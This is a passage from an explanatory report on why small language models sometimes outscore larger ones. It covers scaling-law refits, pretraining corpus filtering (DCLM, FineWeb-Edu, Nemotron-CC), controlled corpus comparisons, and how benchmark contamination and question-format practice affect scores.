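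The refit deserves more trust than the published constants, but not a great deal. It fits the recovered runs much better, with a log-likelihood of 880 against 562 (or 838 for the unrounded 2022 constants). However, 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the longest run in the 2022 study, and the estimate of B is imprecise, so a tie under the refit is compatible with a small lead for either model.

The choice of constants has an even bigger effect on the largest rival that a small model could match. Suppose the rival was trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 was. Under the published constants, a 7B model would match a rival of about 25 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens, and one of about 900 billion with unlimited tokens. Under the refit, the figures are 13 billion and 26 billion. So if the refit is right, a 7B model could not catch this rival at 30 billion parameters, however much text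 it trained on, as long as the two shared an architecture and a corpus.

Some real reversals are too large for tokens to explain under the refit:

- Mistral 7B led Llama 2 13B by 4.5 points on MMLU. Even if Lambert's rumored 10 trillion tokens were right for it, its predicted loss would be 2.035, slightly worse than Llama 2's 2.030.
- LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3, which had roughly 300 billion tokens. To match GPT-3's predicted loss, LLaMA would have needed about 5.6 trillion, nearly three times what Meta gave the later Llama 2. Under the published 2022 constants it would have needed only about 1.3 trillion.
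- Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored almost 25 points above the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on multilingual arithmetic. For its predicted loss to be worse than Qwen3's, Apertus would have to have had fewer than about 170 billion tokens, a smaller budget than GPT-3's, which is implausible for a model released in 2025.

These comparisons are rough because the models were trained on different corpora. The arithmetic scores also come from instruction-tuned models, and the formula does not include their post-training. But the Apertus gap is too large for any reasonable adjustment to the token count to close.

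Training a smaller model on more tokens can be worthwhile even if it only matches a larger one. Training the 7B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about four times as much compute as training the 13B model on 2 trillion, or 4.7 × 10^23 more operations. But the 7B model then uses about 12 billion fewer operations for every token it processes, which offsets the extra training compute after roughly 40 trillion tokens across all users.

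### Olmicro: matching peers on fewer tokens

If training tokens explain the rankings, a model trained on half as many tokens as a rival of equal size should score lower. On November 30, 2026, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a model family that is a good test of this. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that share one recipe. Ai2 also published the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

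Ai2 pretrained each model in proportion to its size, using 2,000 tokens per parameter and not counting the parameters that convert tokens into vectors, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report. Pretraining therefore ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then trains on another 100 billion tokens of selected text and 100 billion to extend the length of passage it can handle. The corpus holds about 6 trillion tokens, which limits this approach to models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

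Ai2 ran the Olmicro models and 37 other open base models through the same evaluation software. The score is an average over five groups of tests: multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects, multiple-choice questions in other subjects, questions with written answers, mathematics, and code. Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5 after training on 5.27 trillion tokens, and SmolLM3 3B averaged 56.7 after training on 11.2 trillion. Ai2 also estimated training compute for the models with published token counts that were not trained by distillation. Of these, only Falcon-H1 scored higher than Olmicro with similar training compute.

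The formula predicts only a small advantage for SmolLM3, so this result is a less serious problem for the token account than it looks. Under the 2024 constants, SmolLM3's predicted loss is only 0.020 lower, and nearly half of that comes from its slightly larger size. The Olmicro family offers a rough way to convert loss into points. Its average rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, while the predicted loss falls by 0.36, so 0.020 corresponds to about 1.6 points. The measured gap was 0.2 points, so Olmicro scored roughly a point and a half higher than its parameters and tokens would suggest. At several trillion tokens, a model of this size has already gained most of what more tokens can give it, so doubling the token count makes little difference.

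The average also hides large differences between subjects. Olmicro 2.7B trails Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and code, according to PyTorchKR. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reports that Olmicro leads on questions with written answers, which include reading comprehension, with 68.6 against 67.8 for SmolLM3 3B and 64.5 for Qwen2.5 3B. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Olmicro. If token count alone determined rank, Qwen2.5 should lead in reading as well as in mathematics. According to Local Model Watch, the models that beat Olmicro in mathematics and code had training that emphasized those subjects.

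Olmicro's efficiency could come from its architecture, better data, or both. In four out of five layers, Olmicro replaces attention, the usual mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens, with a recurrent mechanism that keeps a fixed-size running summary. PyTorchKR reports that Ai2 chose this design because, in experiments with an earlier model, it learned more from the same data than a standard network did. SmolLM3 and Olmicro differ in both architecture and corpus, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

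Larger models give a similar result. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* announcement, the model performs about as well as Qwen2.5 32B at one third of the training cost. The two have the same number of parameters, so the difference in cost comes mostly from OLMo 2 being trained on 6 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on as many as 18 trillion. The 2024 constants predict a loss difference of only about 0.015, too small to expect a clear winner.

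The gap between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is harder to explain by training tokens. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3 32B on about 6 trillion tokens each, so the formula predicts the same loss for both, yet OLMo 3 scored about 15 points higher on the multilingual arithmetic test. Some of that gap may come from post-training. When Ai2 applied 400 steps of reinforcement learning to the Olmicro 2.7B base model, its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 37.4% to 77.3%. But base models of similar size also differ, and post-training can't explain those differences. DCLM, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, matched Llama 3 8B with less training compute, and its developers put most of their effort into filtering the training text.

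## The case that data filtering explains the reversals

The scaling law treats all tokens alike. A page of cookie notices takes up as many tokens as an equally long page of clear explanation, but a model learns much less from it. If one developer cleans its text far better than another, its smaller model could beat the other's larger one even when trained on no more tokens. Testing this means keeping the network, the training recipe and the token count fixed and changing only the corpus. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the first large-scale testbed for such comparisons and ran 416 experiments on it. The project's short name, DCLM, also refers to the corpus it produced and to the 7-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Llama 3 8B.

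### From a web crawl to clean text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Li and colleagues started from all its data up to the end of 2022, about 240 trillion tokens, and kept 3.8 trillion. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, reduced 96 snapshots to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released. They tested their choices at each step by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text and comparing their scores.

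The first step is text extraction. A snapshot stores each page as raw HTML, with its menus, advertisements and copyright lines. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text files, but these keep much of the clutter. In a sample Li and colleagues took, the ready-made files averaged 2,824 tokens per page, while a stricter extraction program produced 1,329. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on both versions and measured a core score out of 100, the average of 22 chance-corrected test scores. The stricter extraction raised the core score from 20.7 to 24.1.

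Penedo and colleagues next used a small classifier to estimate how likely each page was to be in English, and kept pages that scored at least 0.65. They also dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content.

Rule-based filters then remove pages that show signs of poor text. To find useful rules, Penedo and colleagues compared over 50 statistics, such as average line length, between a better and a worse version of the same old snapshot, looking for ranges that were more common in the worse version. After testing, they kept three rules. These remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

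Deduplication removes pages that are nearly the same as others. The usual method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and passes them through many hash functions, which turn text into numbers. For each function it keeps only the smallest number. Two pages share that number with a probability s, the fraction of all their sequences that they have in common. Penedo and colleagues used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The probability of that is

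P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages that share half their sequences have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% for pages that share 75%, and pages that share 90% are almost certain to count as duplicates.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all the snapshots together, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them scored little better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, and it included more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. They hypothesize that the gain comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, while a page that reappears in a few dozen snapshots may be worth keeping.

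### Scoring pages with a classifier

These steps remove broken and repetitive pages. The next step removes most of the remaining pages. A trained classifier scores each one, and the developer keeps only those above a cutoff.

Li and colleagues filtered web pages with fastText, a simple program that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighboring words. They trained it on 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. Some of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly synthetic instructions and responses. The rest came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example joined a question to its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least five. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed the rule-based filters. The classifier therefore learned to tell clear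 answers to questions from ordinary web text. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

Both the positive examples and the cutoff mattered. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, with the same negative examples each time.

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and the Reddit forum | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
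| OpenHermes 2.5 and the Reddit forum | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and the Reddit forum | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, linked web pages and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Filters that used instructions and forum answers as positive examples worked better than filters that used Wikipedia and books, which most people would call good writing. OpenAI used positive examples similar to Wikipedia and books for GPT-3.

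FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, instead defines quality as educational value. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to avoid favoring highly technical pages. Because rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, they trained a small model to predict the ratings and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU hours. Pages with a predicted score of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb.

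In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than the one trained on FineWeb, but predicted Reddit posts and general web pages worse.

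*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a study from Nvidia, compared the two versions of FineWeb-Edu in 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens each. The version with the stricter cutoff scored 3.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge but lower on two commonsense tests, by 4.7 points on HellaSwag and 2.4 on WinoGrande. Both versions averaged 53.2 across ten tests.

The two classifiers also select largely different pages. Su and colleagues applied both to one snapshot and collected every page that at least one of them rated highly. Both classifiers rated only 10% of those pages highly. Another 35% passed only the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and 54% passed only the DCLM one.

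Human judgments of text quality were no better a guide. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to mark 499 random pages as good or bad training text. The filter that agreed with them most, which used a language model to judge each page, scored about 82% on a standard measure of agreement where guessing gives 50%. Several fastText classifiers scored only about 73% but produced better models. In practice, a high-quality page is one that raises benchmark scores, so a filter may partly select text that resembles the tests.

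### DCLM with everything else fixed

MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% among models that differed only in the details of the classifier used to filter their training data. All had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 280 billion tokens, so neither parameter count nor token count can explain the gap. The next table compares the finished DCLM corpus with FineWeb-Edu under the same training recipe and includes three outside models for scale. Meta has not published the corpora behind its Llama models.

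| Model or corpus | Parameters | Training tokens | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 7B | 138B | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 7B | 276B | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM | 7B | 138B | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM | 7B | 276B | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 2T | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DCLM with added code and mathematics | 7B | 2.6T | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7B | unpublished | 57.0 | 62.7 |
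| Llama 3 | 8B | 15T | 57.6 | 66.2 |

On both measures, the model trained on 138 billion DCLM tokens beat the one trained on twice as many FineWeb-Edu tokens. Another DCLM model, trained on a seventh as many tokens as Llama 2 7B, nearly matched it on the core score and beat it by five points on MMLU. Under the refitted 2024 constants, cutting the tokens that far should raise a 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.07, the same increase as shrinking the model to about 2.7 billion parameters while keeping all 2 trillion tokens.

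The largest DCLM model came within 2.5 points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, though Llama 3 used 6.6 times as much compute. The DCLM model also scored eight points above the 55.6% that Mistral AI reported for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on a similar number of tokens. The scaling law predicts a lower loss for the larger Llama 2 with either the 2022 or the 2024 constants. The two MMLU scores come from different setups, and DCLM's recipe was newer than Meta's, so not all of the eight points can be credited to the corpus. Still, filtering could explain this kind of reversal, which token counts do not.

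The effect of a corpus can also depend on the training recipe. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without the classifier at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. The classifier raised MMLU from 25.4% to 29.2% at the lower rate and from 25.5% to 38.3% at the higher rate. Both models trained without the classifier scored at chance, so MMLU could not measure any benefit they got from the better recipe. The classifier's effect on the core score was steadier, at 2.7 points with the lower rate and 4.4 with the higher one. Several of the larger MMLU differences in this literature involve a model near chance, and they probably exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the two models.

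Contamination doesn't seem to explain DCLM's results. Li and colleagues removed matching MMLU questions and answer options from the corpus and trained another model, which scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on the original corpus. Models trained on the corpus alone do poorly in mathematics and code, and Li and colleagues added text from both areas for their largest model.

### Mixing and rewriting

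Developers usually mix filtered web text with other sources. Li and colleagues tested a common mixture in which one third of the text came from books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site. The mixture raised the core score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older corpus with only rule-based filters, and by 1.4 points with RefinedWeb, which was cleaned more carefully. With DCLM's web text, it lowered the score by 1.2 points. The other sources apparently help mainly by making up for poor web text, at least on tests with little mathematics or code.

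Aggressive filtering leaves a developer short of text. Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-duplicates across snapshots shrinks FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion tokens to 0.2 trillion, and DCLM from 3.8 trillion to about 1 trillion. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat such a corpus many times, and earlier research found that returns diminish after about four passes. Developers therefore have to trade strict filtering against token count, and the strictest filters are easiest to use for small models with short training runs.

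Su and colleagues tried to get around this limit in two ways. They first combined three classifiers, DCLM's and two built in the style of FineWeb-Edu's. Each classifier sorted all the pages into 20 equal groups by rank, and each page received the best of its three ranks. In a test on 13 snapshots, the combination rated 25% of the text highly, against 11% for DCLM's classifier and 8% for FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on the text it selected scored at least as well on average (59.4, against 58.4 and 59.0).

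Their second method was to rewrite pages with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model. It turned low-rated pages into cleaner text in the style of Wikipedia, and rewrote high-rated pages in several forms, including summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs. Su and colleagues placed these pairs, some of which were multiple-choice, after the passages they came from. The full Nemotron-CC corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Its highest-quality part, Nemotron-CC-HQ, has 1.1 trillion tokens, with 0.6 trillion from real pages and 0.5 trillion from the question-and-answer material.

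They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73% from the corpus under test and 27% from a fixed mixture of other sources. Across ten tests, the models averaged 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with Nemotron-CC-HQ. Nemotron-CC-HQ led DCLM by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA (a five-option test about everyday situations), 5.9 on ARC-Challenge and 5.6 on MMLU. Its lead was less than half a point on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande.

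An 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3%. The formula predicts no gap, because the two models had nearly the same size and the same number of training tokens. Nvidia's model also led by 3.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on HellaSwag, but it trailed by up to 1.3 points on six other tests. Without MMLU, both models average 64.1, so the better corpus helped on some tests but not all.

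### Open-sci-ref: many corpora under one recipe

*OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete comparison of open corpora. The group, based around the German nonprofit LAION and the Juelich Supercomputing Centre, trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 or 1.7 billion parameters and token budgets of up to 1 trillion. It used eight corpora: DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC-HQ, C4, two older mixtures (the Pile and SlimPajama), the English part of the web corpus HPLT 2.0, and CommonCorpus, a pool of openly licensed text.

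Every model had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. The group had tuned the recipe on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which could slightly favor those two datasets. The group scored the models on 11 tests, including the multiple-choice tests described earlier, COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a story) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

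Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 0.66 accuracy with Nemotron-CC-HQ, 0.57 with DCLM and 0.56 with FineWeb-Edu. SmolLM2 1.7B, a well-regarded model from Hugging Face, also averaged 0.66, but it was trained on 11 trillion tokens. On these figures, the right corpus made up for an elevenfold difference in training tokens.

A revised release, *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025), compared nine corpora. It dropped C4 from the main comparison and added Comma-0.1 and MixtureVitae, two more corpora built mainly from openly licensed text. The averages for the three leading corpora, at the same size and token count, changed to 0.67, 0.64 and 0.60. The table shows the percentages for each test in both releases.

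| Test | Nemotron-CC-HQ, first | DCLM, first | FineWeb-Edu, first | Nemotron-CC-HQ, revised | DCLM, revised | FineWeb-Edu, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 24 | 26 | 52 | 40 | 32 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62 | 19 | 20 | 60 | 47 | 23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51 | 44 | 47 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| ARC-Easy | 80 | 76 | 76 | 82 | 77 | 80 |
| BoolQ | 79 | 69 | 67 | 76 | 77 | 75 |
| COPA | 84 | 79 | 81 | 86 | 82 | 84 |
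| HellaSwag | 72 | 70 | 67 | 74 | 74 | 70 |
| LAMBADA | 60 | 68 | 54 | 61 | 70 | 58 |
| OpenBookQA | 43 | 40 | 43 | 44 | 41 | 44 |
| PIQA | 79 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| WinoGrande | 63 | 64 | 63 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Average | 66 | 57 | 56 | 67 | 64 | 60 |

The model trained on DCLM gained seven points between the releases with no change in parameters, tokens or corpus. Both releases list the same learning rate and batch size for these runs. The first release's models used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and the revised ones did not. But the group's own tests found that dropout made no relevant difference, so the cause of the jump is unclear. The three corpora stayed in the same order, but Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM shrank from nine points to three. A gap of a few points between two corpora, with one training run each, is therefore weak evidence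 that one corpus is better.

The broad ranking is more reliable. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the revised averages were 0.64 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, 0.59 for DCLM, 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu, 0.56 for both MixtureVitae and HPLT, 0.55 for SlimPajama, 0.54 for the Pile, 0.50 for Comma-0.1 and 0.47 for CommonCorpus. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM keep the top two places no matter which test is left out. The order was also much the same at all four model sizes, except that MixtureVitae rose from eighth place at the smallest size to fourth at the largest.

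### How much of the gain is the multiple-choice format

MMLU and CommonsenseQA account for about three quarters of Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM in both releases. The two models' scores on HellaSwag and PIQA differ by two points or less, and the model trained on DCLM is well ahead on LAMBADA. Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the revised averages are 69.1 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, 68.1 for DCLM and 67.1 for FineWeb-Edu.

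The two unusual tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, use the lettered format, while ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA use the cloze format, which scores the full text of each answer. In the first release, the DCLM model got 76% on the easier ARC questions but was at chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. A model that can answer school science questions should know at least some of the answers on those two tests, so it probably failed to connect answers to letters, which is the explanation Nezhurina and colleagues give. Nearly half of Nemotron-CC-HQ is synthetic text with questions and answers, some of them multiple choice, and this text teaches the lettered format during pretraining.

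Three other results suggest that benchmark scores depend on how the answers are scored. Hugging Face's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 350 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens, scored 37% on MMLU in Penedo and colleagues' evaluation, which compares the full text of the answers. The same kind of run scored 25% in the open-sci-ref evaluation, which compares letters. With 7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues found that DCLM led FineWeb-Edu by close to ten points when they scored letters, but the two were about level when they scored full answers.

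The third case is MixtureVitae, a pretraining dataset with a large amount of instruction, reasoning, mathematics and code data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens beat the FineWeb-Edu model by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 64 to 59.

The revised DCLM model scored 40% on MMLU and 47% on CommonsenseQA without a large share of synthetic training data, so a model can also learn the format in other ways. DCLM's classifier favors text that looks like questions and answers, which may help. More training tokens may also help, since an earlier 1.4-billion-parameter DCLM model trained on 4 trillion tokens scored 47% on MMLU and 62% on CommonsenseQA.

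Synthetic text matters less for these tests in larger models. Su and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on a blend that repeated its best pages eight times, and another on a blend in which synthetic versions replaced four of the repeats. The second model's average score was 0.9 points higher, but it gained only 0.2 on MMLU and 0.6 on CommonsenseQA. A model of this size can apparently handle lettered answers without synthetic text. Question-and-answer pairs were also only one of several kinds of synthetic text in that experiment.

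Full-answer scoring has its own problems. Li and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored between 43% and 44% on MMLU with full-answer scoring and between 56% and 62% with letter scoring. Full-answer scoring works better for small models and worse for larger ones, so it doesn't establish how much more knowledge one 7-billion-parameter model has than another.

Small base models trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ did better on tests with lettered answers. They also made a real but modest gain on ARC, where the format can't be the reason. Answering lettered questions is a useful skill, but instruction tuning can teach it later, so a lead of this kind between base models may disappear in the finished models. It is therefore too strong to say that Nemotron-CC-HQ is simply the better corpus.

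Leaving out the two lettered tests also changes the comparison with SmolLM2. On the other nine, SmolLM2 averages 67.9 after 11 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5 1.5B averages 66.7 after 18 trillion. All three reference models, even the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, are within about a point and a half of SmolLM2 after 1 trillion tokens each. This may be partly because models of this size improve little on these tests with further training, whatever the corpus. Nezhurina and colleagues do not present the SmolLM2 result as a controlled comparison, because SmolLM2 also differs in architecture, tokenizer and recipe.

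Old and lightly filtered corpora produce weaker models. A model trained on 300 billion tokens of CommonCorpus averages only about 53 on the nine tests, while one trained on the same number of FineWeb-Edu tokens averages 64. The letter format can't explain this gap, since both models score near chance on the lettered tests. Filtering and the choice of sources clearly matter, but the score gaps among the best modern corpora are much smaller than the gap between them and raw text.

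### EuroLLM: more parameters and a lower score

By contrast, extra parameters didn't help EuroLLM, a model family that European groups built to cover many languages. According to the first open-sci-ref release, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM scored lower on the 11 tests than the 7-billion-parameter DCLM model, even though it used slightly more compute. It scored about the same as a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

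The smaller EuroLLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 0.52. It was trained on 4 trillion tokens, at least half of them English, with FineWeb-Edu as a core part. The reference model of the same size averaged 0.57 in the revised release after training on only 300 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens, with a thirteenth of the compute. Test format doesn't fully explain the gap. Both models are near chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, but the reference model still leads by 0.64 to 0.58 on the other nine tests.

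Nezhurina and colleagues first blamed the mixture of languages. A fixed number of training tokens spread over many languages leaves fewer for English, and a small network has to store every language. But EuroLLM 1.7B saw around 2 trillion English tokens, more than six times as many as the reference model saw in total. If languages are the cause, the harm must come from learning them together and not just from having less English. In the revised release, the researchers are more cautious, noting that EuroLLM also differs from the reference models in tokenizer, architecture and recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

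A more basic objection is that all 11 tests are in English, so they don't measure what a model learned about Finnish or Portuguese. If half of a model's training tokens are in other languages, it will look inefficient on these tests even if training went as planned.

Nezhurina and colleagues tried to answer this with professionally translated MMLU questions. The reference model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, which is almost entirely English, did as well as EuroLLM 1.7B or better in several languages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because EuroLLM 1.7B scored only 27% on MMLU in English, barely above chance. Its scores on a translated version of the same lettered multiple-choice test therefore can't show much about how well it knows other languages. The reference model had learned the test format from its synthetic text, and its scores may also reflect foreign-language pages that slipped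 through Nemotron-CC's loose language filter. The test doesn't measure writing, and the group expects its English-trained models to write poor Finnish.

EuroLLM does better on the multilingual arithmetic test by Enevoldsen and colleagues. Averaged over 15 languages, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM easily beat the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a mostly English model, but in English alone OLMo 2 is probably ahead. The ranking of the two families depends on how well the test's languages match those each developer chose to train on.

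## The case that scores reflect how closely training data match the tests

EuroLLM scores poorly on English tests but respectably on multilingual ones, so its rank depends partly on whether a test measures what its developers trained it to do. Some researchers think that small models likewise often beat larger ones because their developers prepared them better for the test, and that such leads are weak evidence of greater general ability.

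A model can be prepared for a test in four ways. Its training data can include the test questions themselves, which makes the score nearly worthless. The data can include other questions in the same format, which teach the model how to pick a lettered answer. The data can include a lot of text on the test's subjects, which is how a model learns them. The developer can also try several corpora and keep the one whose models score best, which can favor any of the other three even if no one intends it.

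### Copied test questions

A base model often keeps writing after it answers a question, and the extra text can reveal its training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), researchers used this to look for leaked questions from 20 benchmarks in four open base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it write up to its output limit, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the correct answer, without having seen it in the prompt.

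Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 80.1% of GSM8K, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It also reproduced a typo from one of the HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 0.8% of GSM8K, none of OpenBookQA and 9.1% of HumanEval. None of the four models leaked a complete question from HellaSwag or PIQA, and none leaked more than 6.9% of MMLU. Every model appeared to leak about 13% of WinoGrande, but WinoGrande sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write the second from the first.

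The researchers then recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This penalty is too harsh, because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. Leaving out the leaked questions instead lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point and keeps it in first place, but this is too lenient, because ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it didn't write out.

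GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, gives the clearest sign that leaks raised ERNIE's scores. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked GPQA questions right and 50% of the others. No GPQA questions leaked to the other three models, which scored between 48% and 51%. The benefit is less obvious on GSM8K, where ERNIE still got about 87% of the unleaked questions right, against 85% for the best of the other three.

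Small models show signs of contamination on GSM8K too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores for four of them. The score is the share of questions for which a statistical check suggests that the text was in the model's training data. It ranges from 21% for Gemma 2 2B to 78% for Falcon3 3B. All four models scored 0% on a variant of GSM8K that keeps the wording and numbers but changes the solutions by redefining the arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that the original text must have leaked into the training data. However, solutions with redefined operators could look unfamiliar to any model, contaminated or not, so the contrast is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems.

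*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, considers GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. But it says contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores, because models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. Contamination can't explain the gaps between model families on the multilingual arithmetic test by Enevoldsen and colleagues, though, because that test changes the names and numbers in every problem.

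Finding test questions in a corpus also doesn't show that they raised a model's score. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports that 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions are contaminated in the DCLM corpus. But when Li and colleagues removed matching MMLU text from that corpus and trained a new model, its score didn't fall. Very few GSM8K questions were contaminated in DCLM, which uses web pages up to 2022, but 5.5% were in a web crawl from January 2025.

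The direct evidence that overlap with training data helps on commonsense tests is older and modest. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) reported that on Winograd-style questions, the kind used in WinoGrande, accuracy was 3% to 10% higher when the question resembled passages in the pretraining text. On the original Winograd set, though, accuracy was lower on the questions with the closest matches than on those without similar passages.

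### Practice with the question format

A model can improve its score on a test without seeing any of the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training. Examples include adding instruction data to a pretraining corpus, rewriting documents as questions and answers, and choosing a data mix by its benchmark results. They don't regard any of this as cheating, but argue that developers do it to very different degrees, so comparing their base models directly is misleading.

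They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, and r is the chance level. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

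Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model went through the material three times. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

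The pattern was the same for families. Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 outscored Llama 2 at every level of compute, and all the Pythia models scored at chance. Afterwards, the three families scored nearly the same at a given level of compute. Across all 56 models, the adjustment moved a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

To test whether task training could create such gaps, the researchers trained some copies of older models on the task material. The trained copies led the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Training both groups further on the same material cut the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

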